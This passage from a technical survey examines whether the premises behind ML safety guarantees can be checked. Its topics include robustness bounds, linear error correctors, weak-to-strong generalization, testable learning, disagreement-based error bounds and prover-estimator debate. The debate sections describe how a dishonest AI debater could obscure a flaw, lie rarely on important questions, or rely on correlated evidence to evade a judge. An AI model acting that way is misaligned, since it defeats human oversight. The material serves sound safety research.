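On MNIST, the network was close to the estimated limit. On CIFAR-10, the geometry of the images explains at most 29 of the 53 percentage points. The gap may be larger, because the last column counts only successful attacks, and a better attack might succeed more often.

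The search covered only some of the regions, so it may have missed one that grows less when enlarged. Apart from sampling error, 29 percent is therefore an upper limit on h. An upper limit can show that geometry doesn't force an error rate of 53 percent, but it can't show that every classifier must have an error rate of at least 29 percent. A table in the paper nevertheless describes the figure as an estimated lower bound for existing classifiers, which is correct only if the search found the region that grows least.

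Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that their estimate converges to h as the numbers of boxes and images grow together, but the proof gives no margin of error for 50,000 images. They also chose the number of boxes based on the result on the test images, which makes the estimate slightly too low. They acknowledge that finding a classifier that errs only in such an error region might be much harder than finding the region itself, or even infeasible.

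Other work supports the conclusion that geometry is not the main problem. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* cites two studies that calculated the lowest possible error under attack on standard datasets and found it to be zero at typical attack sizes. We would expect this from the distances in the first table, since no attack of that size can turn an image of one class into something equally close to another. But like the distances, these calculations rely on a sample, which may lack the pairs of images that lie close together.

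### Correcting errors with a single linear rule

High dimension can also make errors easier to fix. Retraining an AI system to remove one mistake may introduce others. In *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*, Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018) propose leaving the system unchanged and adding a linear rule, called a corrector, that recognises the situation in which the mistake occurred and triggers a different response.

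Let x be the list of activations at the mistake, after centring the data and rescaling them to have equal variance in every direction. In its simplest form, the corrector fires on a new case y if

x·y ≥ x·x

The corrector is useful only if it doesn't fire on cases that the system handles correctly. For a given correct case y, the mistakes x that would cause a false alarm fill a ball whose diameter runs from the origin to y. If the data are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, the smaller ball has a radius of at most 1/2, so it contains at most 2⁻ⁿ of the probability. With 100 dimensions and a billion correct cases, the chance of any false alarm is at most 10⁹ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹.

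Results of this kind are called stochastic separation theorems. Real data don't fill a ball evenly, and Gorban and colleagues extend the theorems to a much wider class of distributions. Their main premise is that the data are not clumped, meaning that every region of tiny volume also has a tiny probability. If the small ball belonging to a correct case y contained 1 percent of the data, and mistakes were distributed like the data, one corrector in 100 would fire on y. If this held for every correct case, a corrector would on average fire on 10 million of the billion correct cases.

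Nobody can check every tiny region of a 100-dimensional space, so Gorban and colleagues measure how often one random data point cannot be separated from another. They compare this rate with the rate for points spread evenly through a ball or over a sphere. The effective dimension of the data is the dimension of the ball or sphere that gives the same rate. For an n-dimensional ball, the average probability that one point can't be separated from another is 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾. If one pair in 1,000 can't be separated, the effective dimension is about 9, even if each data point is a list of 2,000 numbers.

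Estimating effective dimension by counting inseparable pairs works only for fairly low dimensions. A sample of 10,000 points contains about 100 million ordered pairs, and probably none of them will be inseparable whether the effective dimension is 30 or 300. Averaging separability over the whole sample can also make correctors look safer than they are, because mistakes are not random data points. A system is likely to err where right and wrong cases resemble each other, as in Schwarz's matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. A developer should therefore measure separability at the recorded mistakes.

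*Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (2024) describes a more recent corrector that relies less on the shape of the data. It reduces each case to a single number and uses examples to estimate how this number is distributed when the system is right and when it is wrong. With 1,000 examples and a fixed formula for the number, the estimated share of cases below any value is within 0.043 of the true share, with 95 percent confidence. The developer still has to assume that future cases come from the same distribution.

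In *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds*, Zhang (2026) notes that the earlier theorems about separating one mistake from a dataset don't directly apply to separating two classes. Zhang proves a new theorem that two classes with different means become linearly separable with high probability as the dimension grows, if the coordinates are independent, their variances add up to at most a constant, and the direction of projection meets a further condition.

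The further condition matters a great deal. If the variances in 10,000 dimensions add up to 100, the standard deviation along a random direction is only about 0.1. But projecting onto a random direction also shrinks the distance between the two means by a factor of about 100. Means that are 10 apart end up about 0.1 apart, so the classes overlap as much as they would in far fewer dimensions. Independence is also doubtful, and Gorban and colleagues call this hypothesis unrealistic for real data. The limit on total variance can't be tested on a single network, because any finite total is below some constant.

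### Students that outperform their teachers

Concentration makes classifiers vulnerable because many correctly classified inputs lie close to misclassified ones. The same closeness can help a model overcome bad labels. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model (the student) learns from labels supplied by a weaker one (the teacher) and becomes more accurate than the teacher. Alignment researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

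Let α be the teacher's error rate, d the share of examples on which the student disagrees with the teacher, and e the student's own error rate. With two classes, every disagreement is either a correction or a new mistake. The student's errors are its new mistakes plus the teacher's mistakes that it failed to correct, so

e = d + α − 2 × (share of examples corrected)

If the teacher is wrong on 110 of 1,000 examples, and the student disagrees with it on 120 and corrects 95 of its mistakes, the student makes 120 + 110 − (2 × 95) = 40 errors.

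Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use expansion to show that the student must make many corrections. Suppose it always gives neighbouring examples the same label. If it is right about a correctly labelled example, it is then also right about that example's wrongly labelled neighbours. Take the set of correctly labelled examples that the student gets right. Expansion with constant c means that the share of wrongly labelled examples with a neighbour in this set is at least c times the share of correctly labelled examples that the set contains. It follows that

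share corrected ≥ α × c′ × (1 − e), where c′ = c/(1 − α + cα)

Putting this into the equation for e gives the bound:

e ≤ [d − α(2c′ − 1)]/(1 − 2c′α)

Expansion has to hold only for sets that some possible student could produce and that are above a minimum size. As with approximate RIP, this is far less demanding than requiring expansion for all sets.

#### The film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the bound on film reviews. Their teacher was a crude rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if it occurs less often, and gives no label if the counts are equal. It labelled only 6 percent of the reviews. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a network that turns text into a list of numbers. It classified 82 percent of all test reviews correctly, compared with 89 percent for the same classifier trained on true labels.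 A student given only word counts copied the rule and classified 50 percent correctly.

Measuring expansion requires neighbours, defined here as paraphrases. A sample of reviews rarely contains two paraphrases of the same text, so they had to be generated. For example, a negative review complains of an "incredible burden", and the rule wrongly labels it positive. A paraphrasing model rewrites the review without "incredible" or "horrible". GPT-4 then rewrites a randomly chosen sentence to include "horrible", which produces a neighbour that the rule labels correctly. A classifier trained on true labels rejects paraphrases whose sentiment seems to have changed.

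They trained the student five times on different parts of the data. Each time, they calculated the share of wrongly labelled reviews that had a generated neighbour the student got right, and divided it by the student's accuracy on correctly labelled reviews. They used the lowest of the five ratios as their estimate of c.

| | Negative reviews (class 0) | Positive reviews (class 1) |
|---|---|---|
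| Teacher's error, α | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Student's disagreement with teacher, d | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Measured expansion, c | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Computed bound on student's error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's actual error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The student's figures are the worst of the five runs. For negative reviews, c′ is 0.862, and the bound is (0.12 − 0.080)/(1 − 0.190) = 0.05. This is below the teacher's error, so the bound correctly predicts that the student will outperform the teacher. For positive reviews, the bound is above the teacher's error, so it does not predict whether the student will improve on the teacher. In the worst run, the student did slightly worse.

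For reviews that the teacher did not label, a similar theorem bounded the error at 0.37 for negative reviews and 0.33 for positive ones, while the actual errors were 0.16 and 0.29. The bound for negative reviews is very sensitive to the measured expansion, which was 0.16. A value of 0.14 would have raised the bound to about 0.7, which is worse than guessing.

#### Is the computed bound a bound?

The theorem requires the smallest c over every student that training could produce, and five students are unlikely to include the worst. The search can therefore overstate c, which makes the bound too low. For negative reviews, the theorem no longer shows that the student outperforms the teacher if c is below about 0.58.

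The calculation also leaves out a term for reviews on which the student is not robust, meaning that it changes its answer on at least one paraphrase. For negative reviews, the full bound is

0.05 + 0.23 × (share of reviews on which the student is not robust)

If this share is above about 26 percent, the bound exceeds the teacher's error. The measured c treats a review as not robust if even one paraphrase changes the answer. Lang and colleagues prove a version that tolerates some of these changes, but it requires a stronger form of expansion.

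One simplification works in the opposite direction and understates c for any given student. The measurement uses only one generated neighbour per review, so it counts a wrongly labelled review only if the student gets that neighbour right, even if the student gets many of the review's other neighbours right. The net effect of all three simplifications is unknown, so the computed figure is an estimate and may not be a true bound, even though the actual errors stayed below it in this experiment.

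Lang and colleagues prove that expansion can in principle be estimated from a finite sample, but their sample was far too small for the theorem to be useful. The test data contain only about 100 wrongly labelled negative reviews, while the student model weights 768 numbers per review. Under the theorem, the estimate of c could therefore be too high by more than 50, although c can't exceed 1. Finding the worst student on the sample is also computationally intractable.

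The measurement can be more useful for refuting a premise than for confirming one. Lang and colleagues adapted a theorem by Wei and colleagues that requires expansion in the opposite direction, from wrongly to correctly labelled examples. For positive reviews, the theorem needs an expansion constant above 0.49, but the measured value was 0.32. Testing more students could only lower this value, though counting more neighbours could raise it.

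A more basic obstacle is that the check needs true labels to calculate α, to sort the reviews into correctly and wrongly labelled ones, and to train the classifier that filters the paraphrases. A developer with true labels for a sample could measure the student's error on it directly, and the check can't certify a student in a field where nobody knows the right answers. Lang and colleagues say its purpose is to show that expansion occurs in real data.

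### Looking for overlap without true labels

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, propose overlap density, which a developer can estimate without true labels. They assume that some examples contain an easy pattern, which both the weak and the strong model can use, and some a hard pattern, which only the strong model can use. Overlap density is the share of examples that contain both. The weak model labels these examples correctly from the easy pattern, and the strong model can learn the hard pattern from those labels.

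Their detector has two steps:

1. It treats examples on which the weak model has low confidence as containing only the hard pattern.
2. It compares the activations of each remaining example with those of the hard examples. If the largest inner product is high, it counts the example as an overlap.

An algorithm that looks for abrupt changes in the scores sets both thresholds.

The detector's guarantee assumes that each group of examples is normally distributed and that the two patterns occupy separate coordinates. The guarantee weakens as the dimension grows. In 1,000 dimensions, the hard pattern must shift the activations by about 12 standard deviations before the theorem limits the chance of ranking an easy example above an overlapping one to 5 percent. Shin and colleagues also bound the strong model's error, but this bound still relies on the premise of expansion from Lang and colleagues'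 theorem, in this case from the overlapping examples to the hard ones.

Shin and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to label data for a Llama model with 8 billion. Across 19 datasets, they varied the share of detected overlaps in the training data. The Llama model generally improved as this share rose, but training on overlaps alone sometimes hurt its performance because too few examples were left. They found similar patterns in nine datasets where simple rules supplied the labels.

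These results show that the detector finds useful examples, but not necessarily that those examples contain both patterns. The weak model's low-confidence examples probably have more wrong labels, and the detector puts them all in the other group. Cleaner labels could therefore account for part of the improvement. In a simulation with known patterns, the gain did come mainly from examples with only the hard pattern, as the explanation predicts.

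*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) studies constructed data with easy and hard signals, where the weak model can only guess on examples with no easy signals. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the weak model's error is approximately the part of the true labels that the main directions of its activations can't express. A developer can compute these directions without labels but needs true labels to measure that part.

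## Algorithms that test what their own guarantee needs

Lang and colleagues needed good labels to check a theorem about learning from bad ones. Such checks are awkward partly because theorists usually prove a theorem before asking how anyone could test its premise. In *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022) proposed designing the algorithm and the test together, an approach now known as testable learning. The algorithm either returns an answer with its guarantee or returns no answer, which it may do only if the premise is false.

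### What a testable learner promises

The learner receives labelled examples, and an unknown share of the labels may be wrong. It tries to find a classifier whose error is close to opt, the lowest error of any classifier in a chosen class. For a reference distribution D, such as a bell curve, the definition has two parts, each of which must hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

Soundness: if the learner returns a classifier, its error is at most opt + ε, whatever distribution the examples come from.

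Completeness: if the inputs follow D, the learner returns a classifier.

When the inputs do not follow D, the learner may refuse to return a classifier, but any classifier it returns must be good.

The δ in the soundness condition applies to a single run. Suppose δ = 0.05 and a developer whose data fail the test keeps drawing new samples until one passes. Each attempt has up to a 5 percent chance of passing with a bad classifier, so over 20 attempts the chance of at least one such pass could reach 64 percent.

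Measuring the classifier's error on fresh labelled data can't replace the test, as Rubinfeld and Vasilyan explain. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the measured error is 25 percent. The data may violate the premise and the learner may have missed a nearly perfect classifier, or the premise may hold and every classifier in the class may be wrong at least 24 percent of the time. The learner should refuse in the first case and answer in the second, but the measured error is the same in both. A developer who only wants to know how often a filter fails on requests like those in the sample can measure that directly. Testable learning is for developers who also want to know whether the class contains a much better filter.

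### Checking a few averages

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's main example is the halfspace, a classifier that compares a weighted sum of an input's features with a threshold, as a linear probe does. They know of no algorithm that, without assuming anything about the inputs, finds a nearly optimal halfspace from partly wrong labels in less than exponential time. Much faster algorithms exist if the inputs follow a standard bell curve in every direction.

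The proof does not need the data to be Gaussian, which no finite sample can establish. Along the direction of its weights, a halfspace is a step that jumps from −1 to +1 at the threshold. The learner approximates this step with a polynomial that fits badly close to the jump and far out in the tails, so the approximation is good on average if few examples lie in either place. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that few do under any distribution whose low-order moments are close enough to the Gaussian ones. Moments are averages of products of the inputs, such as the average of x₁² or of x₁x₂³.

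The test has three steps:

1. Check that very few examples have any input beyond a fixed limit, and refuse if too many do.
2. Discard the examples beyond the limit.
3. Compute every moment up to a chosen order on the remaining examples, and refuse if any of them is too far from its Gaussian value.

If the data pass, the learner fits a polynomial to the labels and uses its sign as the classifier.

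The limit on the inputs handles rare extreme values, which could otherwise make a moment arbitrarily large without appearing in the sample. The classifier gives every input beyond the limit the same label. If 1 in 1,000 inputs exceed the limit, they add at most 0.1 percentage points to the error. A rare component of the data therefore has little effect on an error rate, although it can greatly distort a density ratio or an average reward.

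With a single input, data that pass without being Gaussian are easy to find. Let x be −√3, 0 or √3, with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. We can compare it with a coin that gives −1 or 1.

| Average of | Gaussian | Three values | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| x⁶ | 15 | 9 | 1 |
| x, x³ and x⁵ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A test of the first five moments correctly accepts the three-valued data, because a quadratic can match any labels on three points and a learner that fits quadratics therefore loses no accuracy. If only √3 has the label +1, for example, the quadratic x²/3 + x/√3 − 1 equals exactly −1, −1 and +1 at the three points.

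The same test rejects the coin because of its fourth moment, even though a straight line can match any labels on the coin's two points. The rejection is unnecessary, but the definition allows it because completeness only requires the test to accept Gaussian data. A developer can therefore conclude from a rejection that the data are not Gaussian, but not that the learner would have failed.

### Accepting more distributions

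Real data are rarely close to one particular bell curve. *Tester-Learners for Halfspaces* (Gollakota, Klivans and colleagues, 2023) gives a test that accepts a whole family of distributions, including all strongly log-concave ones, which have a single peak and thin tails.

Their learner first finds a candidate direction w by minimising a smooth substitute for the error. The test then looks at examples close to the boundary that w defines, and checks that they spread out along the boundary instead of bunching together. For a direction v within the boundary, let Z be the squared distance of an example from the origin along v. A standard inequality gives

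probability that Z exceeds half its average ≥ (average of Z)² / (4 × average of Z²)

If the average of Z² is three times the square of Z's average, as it is for Gaussian data, at least one example in 12 is well spread. The condition has to hold for each of infinitely many directions v. Gollakota and colleagues check them all at once with a convex optimisation program. The program can fail to confirm a true condition, but they prove that it succeeds for every distribution in their family.

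The test and learner run in polynomial time, but the guarantee is weaker. The error is at most a constant times opt, the error of the best halfspace, plus ε. If the constant were 5 and opt were 4 percent, the guarantee would allow an error of 20 percent plus ε. The theorem also covers only halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin.

The stronger bound of opt + ε holds again if the wrong labels follow the Massart model, in which each label is flipped with probability at most η, where η is below one half. The test then accepts all log-concave distributions. But Gollakota and colleagues assume this noise model without testing it. If annotators consistently mislabel one kind of request, the chance of a wrong label for that kind is close to 1, which violates the model.

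### New inputs without labels

The definition so far covers only new examples from the same distribution as the sample. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) extends it to other distributions. The learner receives labelled examples from training and unlabelled examples from deployment. Any classifier it returns must have low error in deployment, and it must return one if the training and deployment inputs have the same distribution.

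For example, suppose a filter classifies requests by whether a single score is above a cutoff, and the labelled requests establish that the right cutoff lies between 0.49 and 0.51. Any cutoff the learner picks in this range can be wrong only about requests that score within it. If none of 3,000 unlabelled user requests scores in the range, the filter's error rate in use is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. This is true even if user requests look nothing like the training requests and the density ratio between them is infinite.

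With many inputs, the region where plausible halfspaces disagree is harder to find, and the paper uses moment tests to estimate how many user requests fall into it. Both cases still require the same cutoff, or the same halfspace, to be right in training and in use, and unlabelled requests can't show whether it is.

### Testing against a limited set of rules

Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, give a general account of why such tests are possible. Total variation distance takes every possible event into account, whereas Bun and colleagues compare only events that some rule in a chosen set F can recognise:

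distance_F(P, Q) = the largest difference, over all rules f in F, between the share of P and the share of Q that f picks out

They call this the fooling distance, because two distributions at distance zero fool every rule in F.

Testing only a set of rules takes far fewer samples than testing every event. Deciding whether 100-bit strings are uniformly random takes on the order of 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, samples if every event counts. With one million rules, about 3,500 samples are enough to estimate the share for each rule to within 0.05, with 95 percent confidence. If every estimate is also within 0.05 of its value under the uniform distribution, the fooling distance is at most 0.1.

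Bun and colleagues prove that any testable learner for a class can be converted into a test of this kind. The converse holds if the learner can query the label of any input. Testing against the class's own rules is therefore close to the minimum a testable learner must do.

Such a test can limit how much a filter's failure rate differs between training and use. If F contains a rule that picks out exactly the requests on which the filter fails, the difference is at most the fooling distance. But nobody can write down that rule without knowing the right answer to every request, so the guarantee must also assume that F contains it.

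In *Relatively Smart*, Dughmi and Pour (2026) ask how small an error a learner can certify from unlabelled data alone. In a simplified version of their example, all but at most 1,000 of one million possible inputs have the same label. If every input is equally common, a learner that sees one label and predicts it everywhere has an expected error of about 0.2 percent. But if half of the data fall on the 1,000 exceptions, the error is 50 percent. The developer can rule this out by counting repeated inputs. Among 1,000 unlabelled examples, equally common inputs produce about 0.5 repeated pairs on average, whereas the skewed data produce about 125. The learner therefore needs only one label to get the low error, but certifying it takes roughly 1,000 unlabelled examples.

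### What the checks cost

A self-check sometimes adds almost no work, but it can also remove much of the benefit of the premise it checks. Two papers show this for property testing, where an algorithm queries a function to decide whether it has some property or is far from having it. *Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) lets the algorithm abstain only if the inputs do not follow the expected distribution. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to halfspaces. The table compares the work required for n inputs, leaving out constants and smaller factors.

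| Task | Premise taken on trust | Premise checked by the algorithm | No premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a nearly optimal halfspace (time) | n to the power 1/ε² | n to the power 1/ε² | Exponential, as far as anyone knows |
| Find a nearly optimal convex set (time) | n to the power √n/ε⁴ | At least exponential in n | Impossible |
| Decide whether a function is a halfspace (queries) | Constant | n^(2/3) | n |
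| Decide whether a function is monotone (queries fixed in advance) | √n | Exponential in a power of n between 1/4 and 1/2 | Exponential in n |
| Decide whether a function is a conjunction (samples) | log n | log n | n |

(A function is monotone if raising an input never lowers the output, and a conjunction if it requires several conditions at once.)

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's result for convex sets is surprising because the usual learner for them also fits polynomials, so one might expect a moment test to work. Their proof replaces the bell curve with a large finite collection of points drawn from it. A test that sees far fewer points than the collection contains can't detect the replacement. In high dimensions, almost none of these points lies between the others, so a convex set can include nearly any selection of them and exclude the rest. The labels already seen therefore don't help predict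 the labels of the remaining points.

The halfspace paper also found that trusting a premise can be risky, because a slight departure from it can raise the number of samples needed. About √n labelled samples are enough to decide whether a function is a halfspace if the data follow a standard bell curve. But any method needs at least about n^(2/3) samples if the variance may differ between directions, however small the permitted difference.

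Even the algorithms in the table that need less computation can be impractical to run. For ε = 0.1, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's formula requires moments up to order 281,000. A later method lowers the exponent to roughly 1/ε², but with 2,048 activations and ε = 0.1 it would still take about 10³³¹ steps. With that many activations, there are about 740 billion moments up to order four alone.

These theorems come closest to AI safety practice with linear probes, because a linear probe is a halfspace. But activations from requests on different topics may form separate clusters, and none of the halfspace tests above is guaranteed to accept clustered data. The theorems are further from practice for deep networks. The sample bound for testing against a limited set of rules applies to any finite set, including all networks of a given size. But for networks with a billion parameters, the bound is in the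 trillions, like the number of requirements in Aligned-PAC learning, and no known algorithm could search through all the networks.

### Allowing rare exceptions

A developer can also keep the algorithm and weaken the premise, as Nelson and colleagues did by replacing RIP with an approximate version. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a method that steers a model's outputs towards high scores without retraining it.

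At each step of writing its output, the model proposes a continuation, and the method accepts it with probability e^(v − B), where v is the continuation's estimated value and B is the highest value possible. This produces exactly the intended distribution for those estimates, but very slowly. If B is 10 and a typical value is 2, the method accepts about one proposal in 3,000. Madhow and colleagues replace B with a learned baseline that depends on what the model has written so far. With a baseline of 3, the method accepts about one proposal in three. Continuations valued above the baseline then appear less often than they should, and the resulting error is roughly proportional to how often the model proposes them.

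The main theorem assumes that in every possible state, at most a fixed share of proposals exceed the baseline. The paper calls this condition coverage, although it doesn't involve a density ratio between training and use. Nobody can check every state, but Madhow and colleagues note that the condition only needs to hold with high probability, which a developer can verify empirically. States that violate it can add error, but no more than the probability of reaching them, because two distributions can differ by at most 1 in total variation. If a developer samples 3,000 states at each of 100 steps and finds no violation, that probability is below about 0.1 percent per step, so the added error could still be 10 percent in total.

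On a diffusion language model, the method matched best-of-N sampling with 20 to 40 percent fewer queries. But its guarantee also requires very accurate value estimates. The bound multiplies their error by e^(2B)/2, which is about 11,000 for B = 5. Keeping the output within 0.1 of the intended distribution would then require a combined error below 0.00001. The score also defines the intended distribution, so the guarantee does not protect against a flawed proxy reward.

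### Bounds from disagreement

Other methods use a classifier's behaviour on new, unlabelled inputs to estimate its accuracy on them. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg and colleagues, 2022) proposes a simple one. If a classifier is right on 90 percent of familiar examples, the developer finds the confidence level that 90 percent of those examples exceed. If 75 percent of the new examples exceed that level, the predicted accuracy is 75 percent. This assumes that confidence and correctness are related in the same way on the new data. Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work without some assumption about how the new data differ from the familiar data, because the same unlabelled inputs are compatible with different labels.

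Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, replace the estimate with a bound. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on familiar inputs and disagree with it on new ones. The argument starts from an identity:

error on new inputs = error on familiar inputs + (disagreement with the truth on new inputs − disagreement with the truth on familiar inputs)

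The premise is that the filter's error rate rises from familiar to new requests by no more than its rate of disagreement with the critic does. Suppose a filter is wrong on 5 percent of familiar requests, and the critic disagrees with it on 2 percent of familiar requests and 20 percent of new ones. Disagreement rises by 18 percentage points, so the filter's error rate on new requests is at most 5 + 18 = 23 percent, plus an allowance for sampling.

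This premise is milder than a limit on density ratios, and it is often plausible because the critic is trained to be as damaging as possible. But it can fail when the critic and the filter share a blind spot. If users begin to write harmful requests in code, and the activations of those requests look like those of harmless ones, a critic that works from the same activations can't tell them apart. The bound may then stay low while the filter misses every coded request, and only labels for the new requests would reveal the failure.

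### A premise that only the honest side needs

If a premise can't be checked, it matters what happens when it is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) aims for a method that becomes less useful but not less safe when a premise is false.

In AI debate, two AI systems argue about a question that is too hard for a human judge, and break it into smaller claims until the judge can decide one. A dishonest debater can choose these smaller claims so that the honest debater can't find the false one. For example, it can claim that the product of two large primes is itself prime, then divide the possible factors into intervals and claim that each contains none. Both debaters can quickly confirm that the number isn't prime, but neither can find the interval with the factor.

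Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the opponent an easier job. One system, the prover, answers the question and supports it with subclaims. A second system, the estimator, only states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the process repeats until a human judges the last subclaim. The prover earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

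Suppose the prover supports a false answer with 12 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither system can identify which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 1 in 12 chance of being false. It can therefore reject the answer without locating the flaw, and the prover can't gain an advantage because it can't identify where the estimator is wrong.

An honest prover can run into the same defence. If all 12 subclaims are true and the answer needs every one of them, a dishonest estimator can claim that exactly one is false, with a 1 in 12 chance for each. The estimator is then completely wrong about the answer but only slightly wrong about each subclaim, so the prover gains little by exposing it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such arguments by assuming that the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of every subclaim by at most ε changes the probability of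 the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. For the argument that needs all 12 subclaims, ρ is 12. If the claim is that most of 12 studies support a drug, and 8 of them do, ρ is only 4.

With d levels of subclaims, the theorem has two parts:

reward of an honest prover with stable arguments ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

average reward of any prover ≤ (share of correct answers)/ρ^(d+1) + η

The lower bound also requires the prover to know the answers to its own subclaims. The upper bound requires neither this nor stability, but it assumes a suitable estimator. For ρ = 4 and d = 2, an honest prover earns at least 0.0156, while a prover that is right 60 percent of the time earns at most 0.0094 + η, where η shrinks as the estimator uses more computation.

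### Does a false premise cost only usefulness?

The upper bound limits the prover's reward, not its errors. If stable arguments don't exist, an honest prover may also receive a reward below 0.0156, and training for reward may not produce an honest prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a trained prover answers almost all questions correctly, but their theorem assumes that stable arguments exist. Without that assumption, safety depends on the developer noticing that the reward is low and discarding the answers.

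The reward then serves the same purpose as the test in testable learning. If the prover earns 0.0150 and η is 0.0003, at least 64 × (0.0150 − 0.0003), or 94 percent, of its answers are correct. This calculation is valid only if the estimator is nearly the best possible, because a dishonest prover can earn just as much against a weak one. The test remains sound even if the stability premise is false.

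The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but its construction needs the true answers and so can't serve as a training method. The estimator may also need too many queries to the prover to be practical. With 12 subclaims per level, η = 0.0003 and a question of 1,000 bits, the formula gives about 7 × 10²² queries, ignoring constants. The growth comes mainly from the number of subclaims, which the theorem treats as a small constant.

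In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train both systems on questions about long texts, starting from Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent with no clear upward trend, and the prover hardly changed. In a sample debate, the estimator gave probabilities near 50 percent at every level, and the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. Small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts are also plausible causes, and Guan and Hou did not test hidden flaws. Still, a developer can't assume that training will produce the estimator the upper bound depends on.

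Both bounds concern averages over questions. A prover that lies on one question in 1,000 lowers the upper bound by only 0.000016, far less than an η of 0.0003. Rare lies about the most important questions could therefore go unnoticed even with stable arguments and an excellent estimator.

Usefulness and safety are no longer separate if developers create stability by voting. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that voting can make an unstable argument stable if each claim has enough independent pieces of evidence, since a majority of them will almost always be right. They acknowledge that safety then requires this independence, and that the protocol doesn't check it.

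*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post, gives an example in which each of 101 pieces of evidence is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with a probability below 10⁻²². If they all rely on the same flawed source, they are all wrong together 10 percent of the time. Checking any single piece gives an error rate of 10 percent in both cases. Even a correlation of 0.01 between errors can make the majority wrong about 0.6 percent of the time, however many pieces the prover adds. A judge could estimate the correlation from past debates whose answers are now known, but a dishonest prover can choose a shared source that those debates never used.

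## How much an unchecked guarantee should count in a safety argument

Before releasing a system, a developer has to weigh the limit in a theorem against the chance that the theorem's premise is false. If A stands for the premise, then

P(harm) = P(harm given A) × P(A) + P(harm given not A) × P(not A)

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) apply this identity to the risks of particle accelerators, using A to mean that a whole scientific argument is sound. They point out that a calculation of a tiny risk gives only P(harm given A).

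Suppose a theorem limits the probability of harm to one in a million if its premise is true, and the developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it is false. Without further evidence, P(harm given not A) could be as high as 1, so the best available limit is

0.000001 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05

That is 5 percent, or 50,000 times the theorem's figure of one in a million. Improving the theorem's figure to one in a billion would leave the limit at 5 percent, while halving the doubt would halve the limit.

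The developer can also lower the limit by finding out what happens when the premise is false. If other evidence shows that P(harm given not A) is at most 1 percent, the limit falls to about 1 in 2,000. Experiments that deliberately violate the premise can provide this evidence, but only for the kinds of violation tested.

When a guarantee claims only modest safety, doubt about whether it holds hardly matters. In Hu and Su's experiment, a 5 percent chance of social pressure would raise the share of missed answers only from 10 to 10.8 percent. Ord and colleagues also find that correcting for a possible flaw in the argument matters mainly when the calculated probability is very low and the stakes are very high. They consider the objection that such a flaw might mean the risk is lower than calculated. It might, but when the calculated risk is one in a million, almost any other value is higher.

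Doubt about the premise does not average out over many uses. If the one-in-a-million limit applies to each request and the premise is false, it is false for all of a billion requests at once. A 5 percent chance that the premise is false therefore leaves the developer with a 5 percent chance of an unknown failure rate, which may be far above the limit. Monitoring will soon reveal the problem if failures are visible and reversible, but may reveal it too late if a single failure is irreversible.

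### Where a figure for the doubt could come from

Ord and colleagues divide the soundness of an argument into three parts: the theory, the model that applies it to a particular case, and the calculation. For a theorem about AI, the calculation is the proof, and a proof checker such as Lean can remove nearly all doubt about it. The premise about the data belongs to the model, which can fail even when the theory is right. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

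Error rates from other fields give a rough idea of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also examine a safety analysis of a particle accelerator with about 30 steps in its argument. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of at least one error.

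These are rates of mistakes, but a theorem without mistakes can still have a false premise. Premises that researchers have measured on real systems are a closer comparison. The error limit for agreement between SAEs was false for the SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained, and none of Mendoza-Smith's SAEs met the counting condition. Separation, taken literally, was false for the house-number images. These cases are too few and too unrepresentative to give a rate, but they don't support treating 5 percent as a cautious default.

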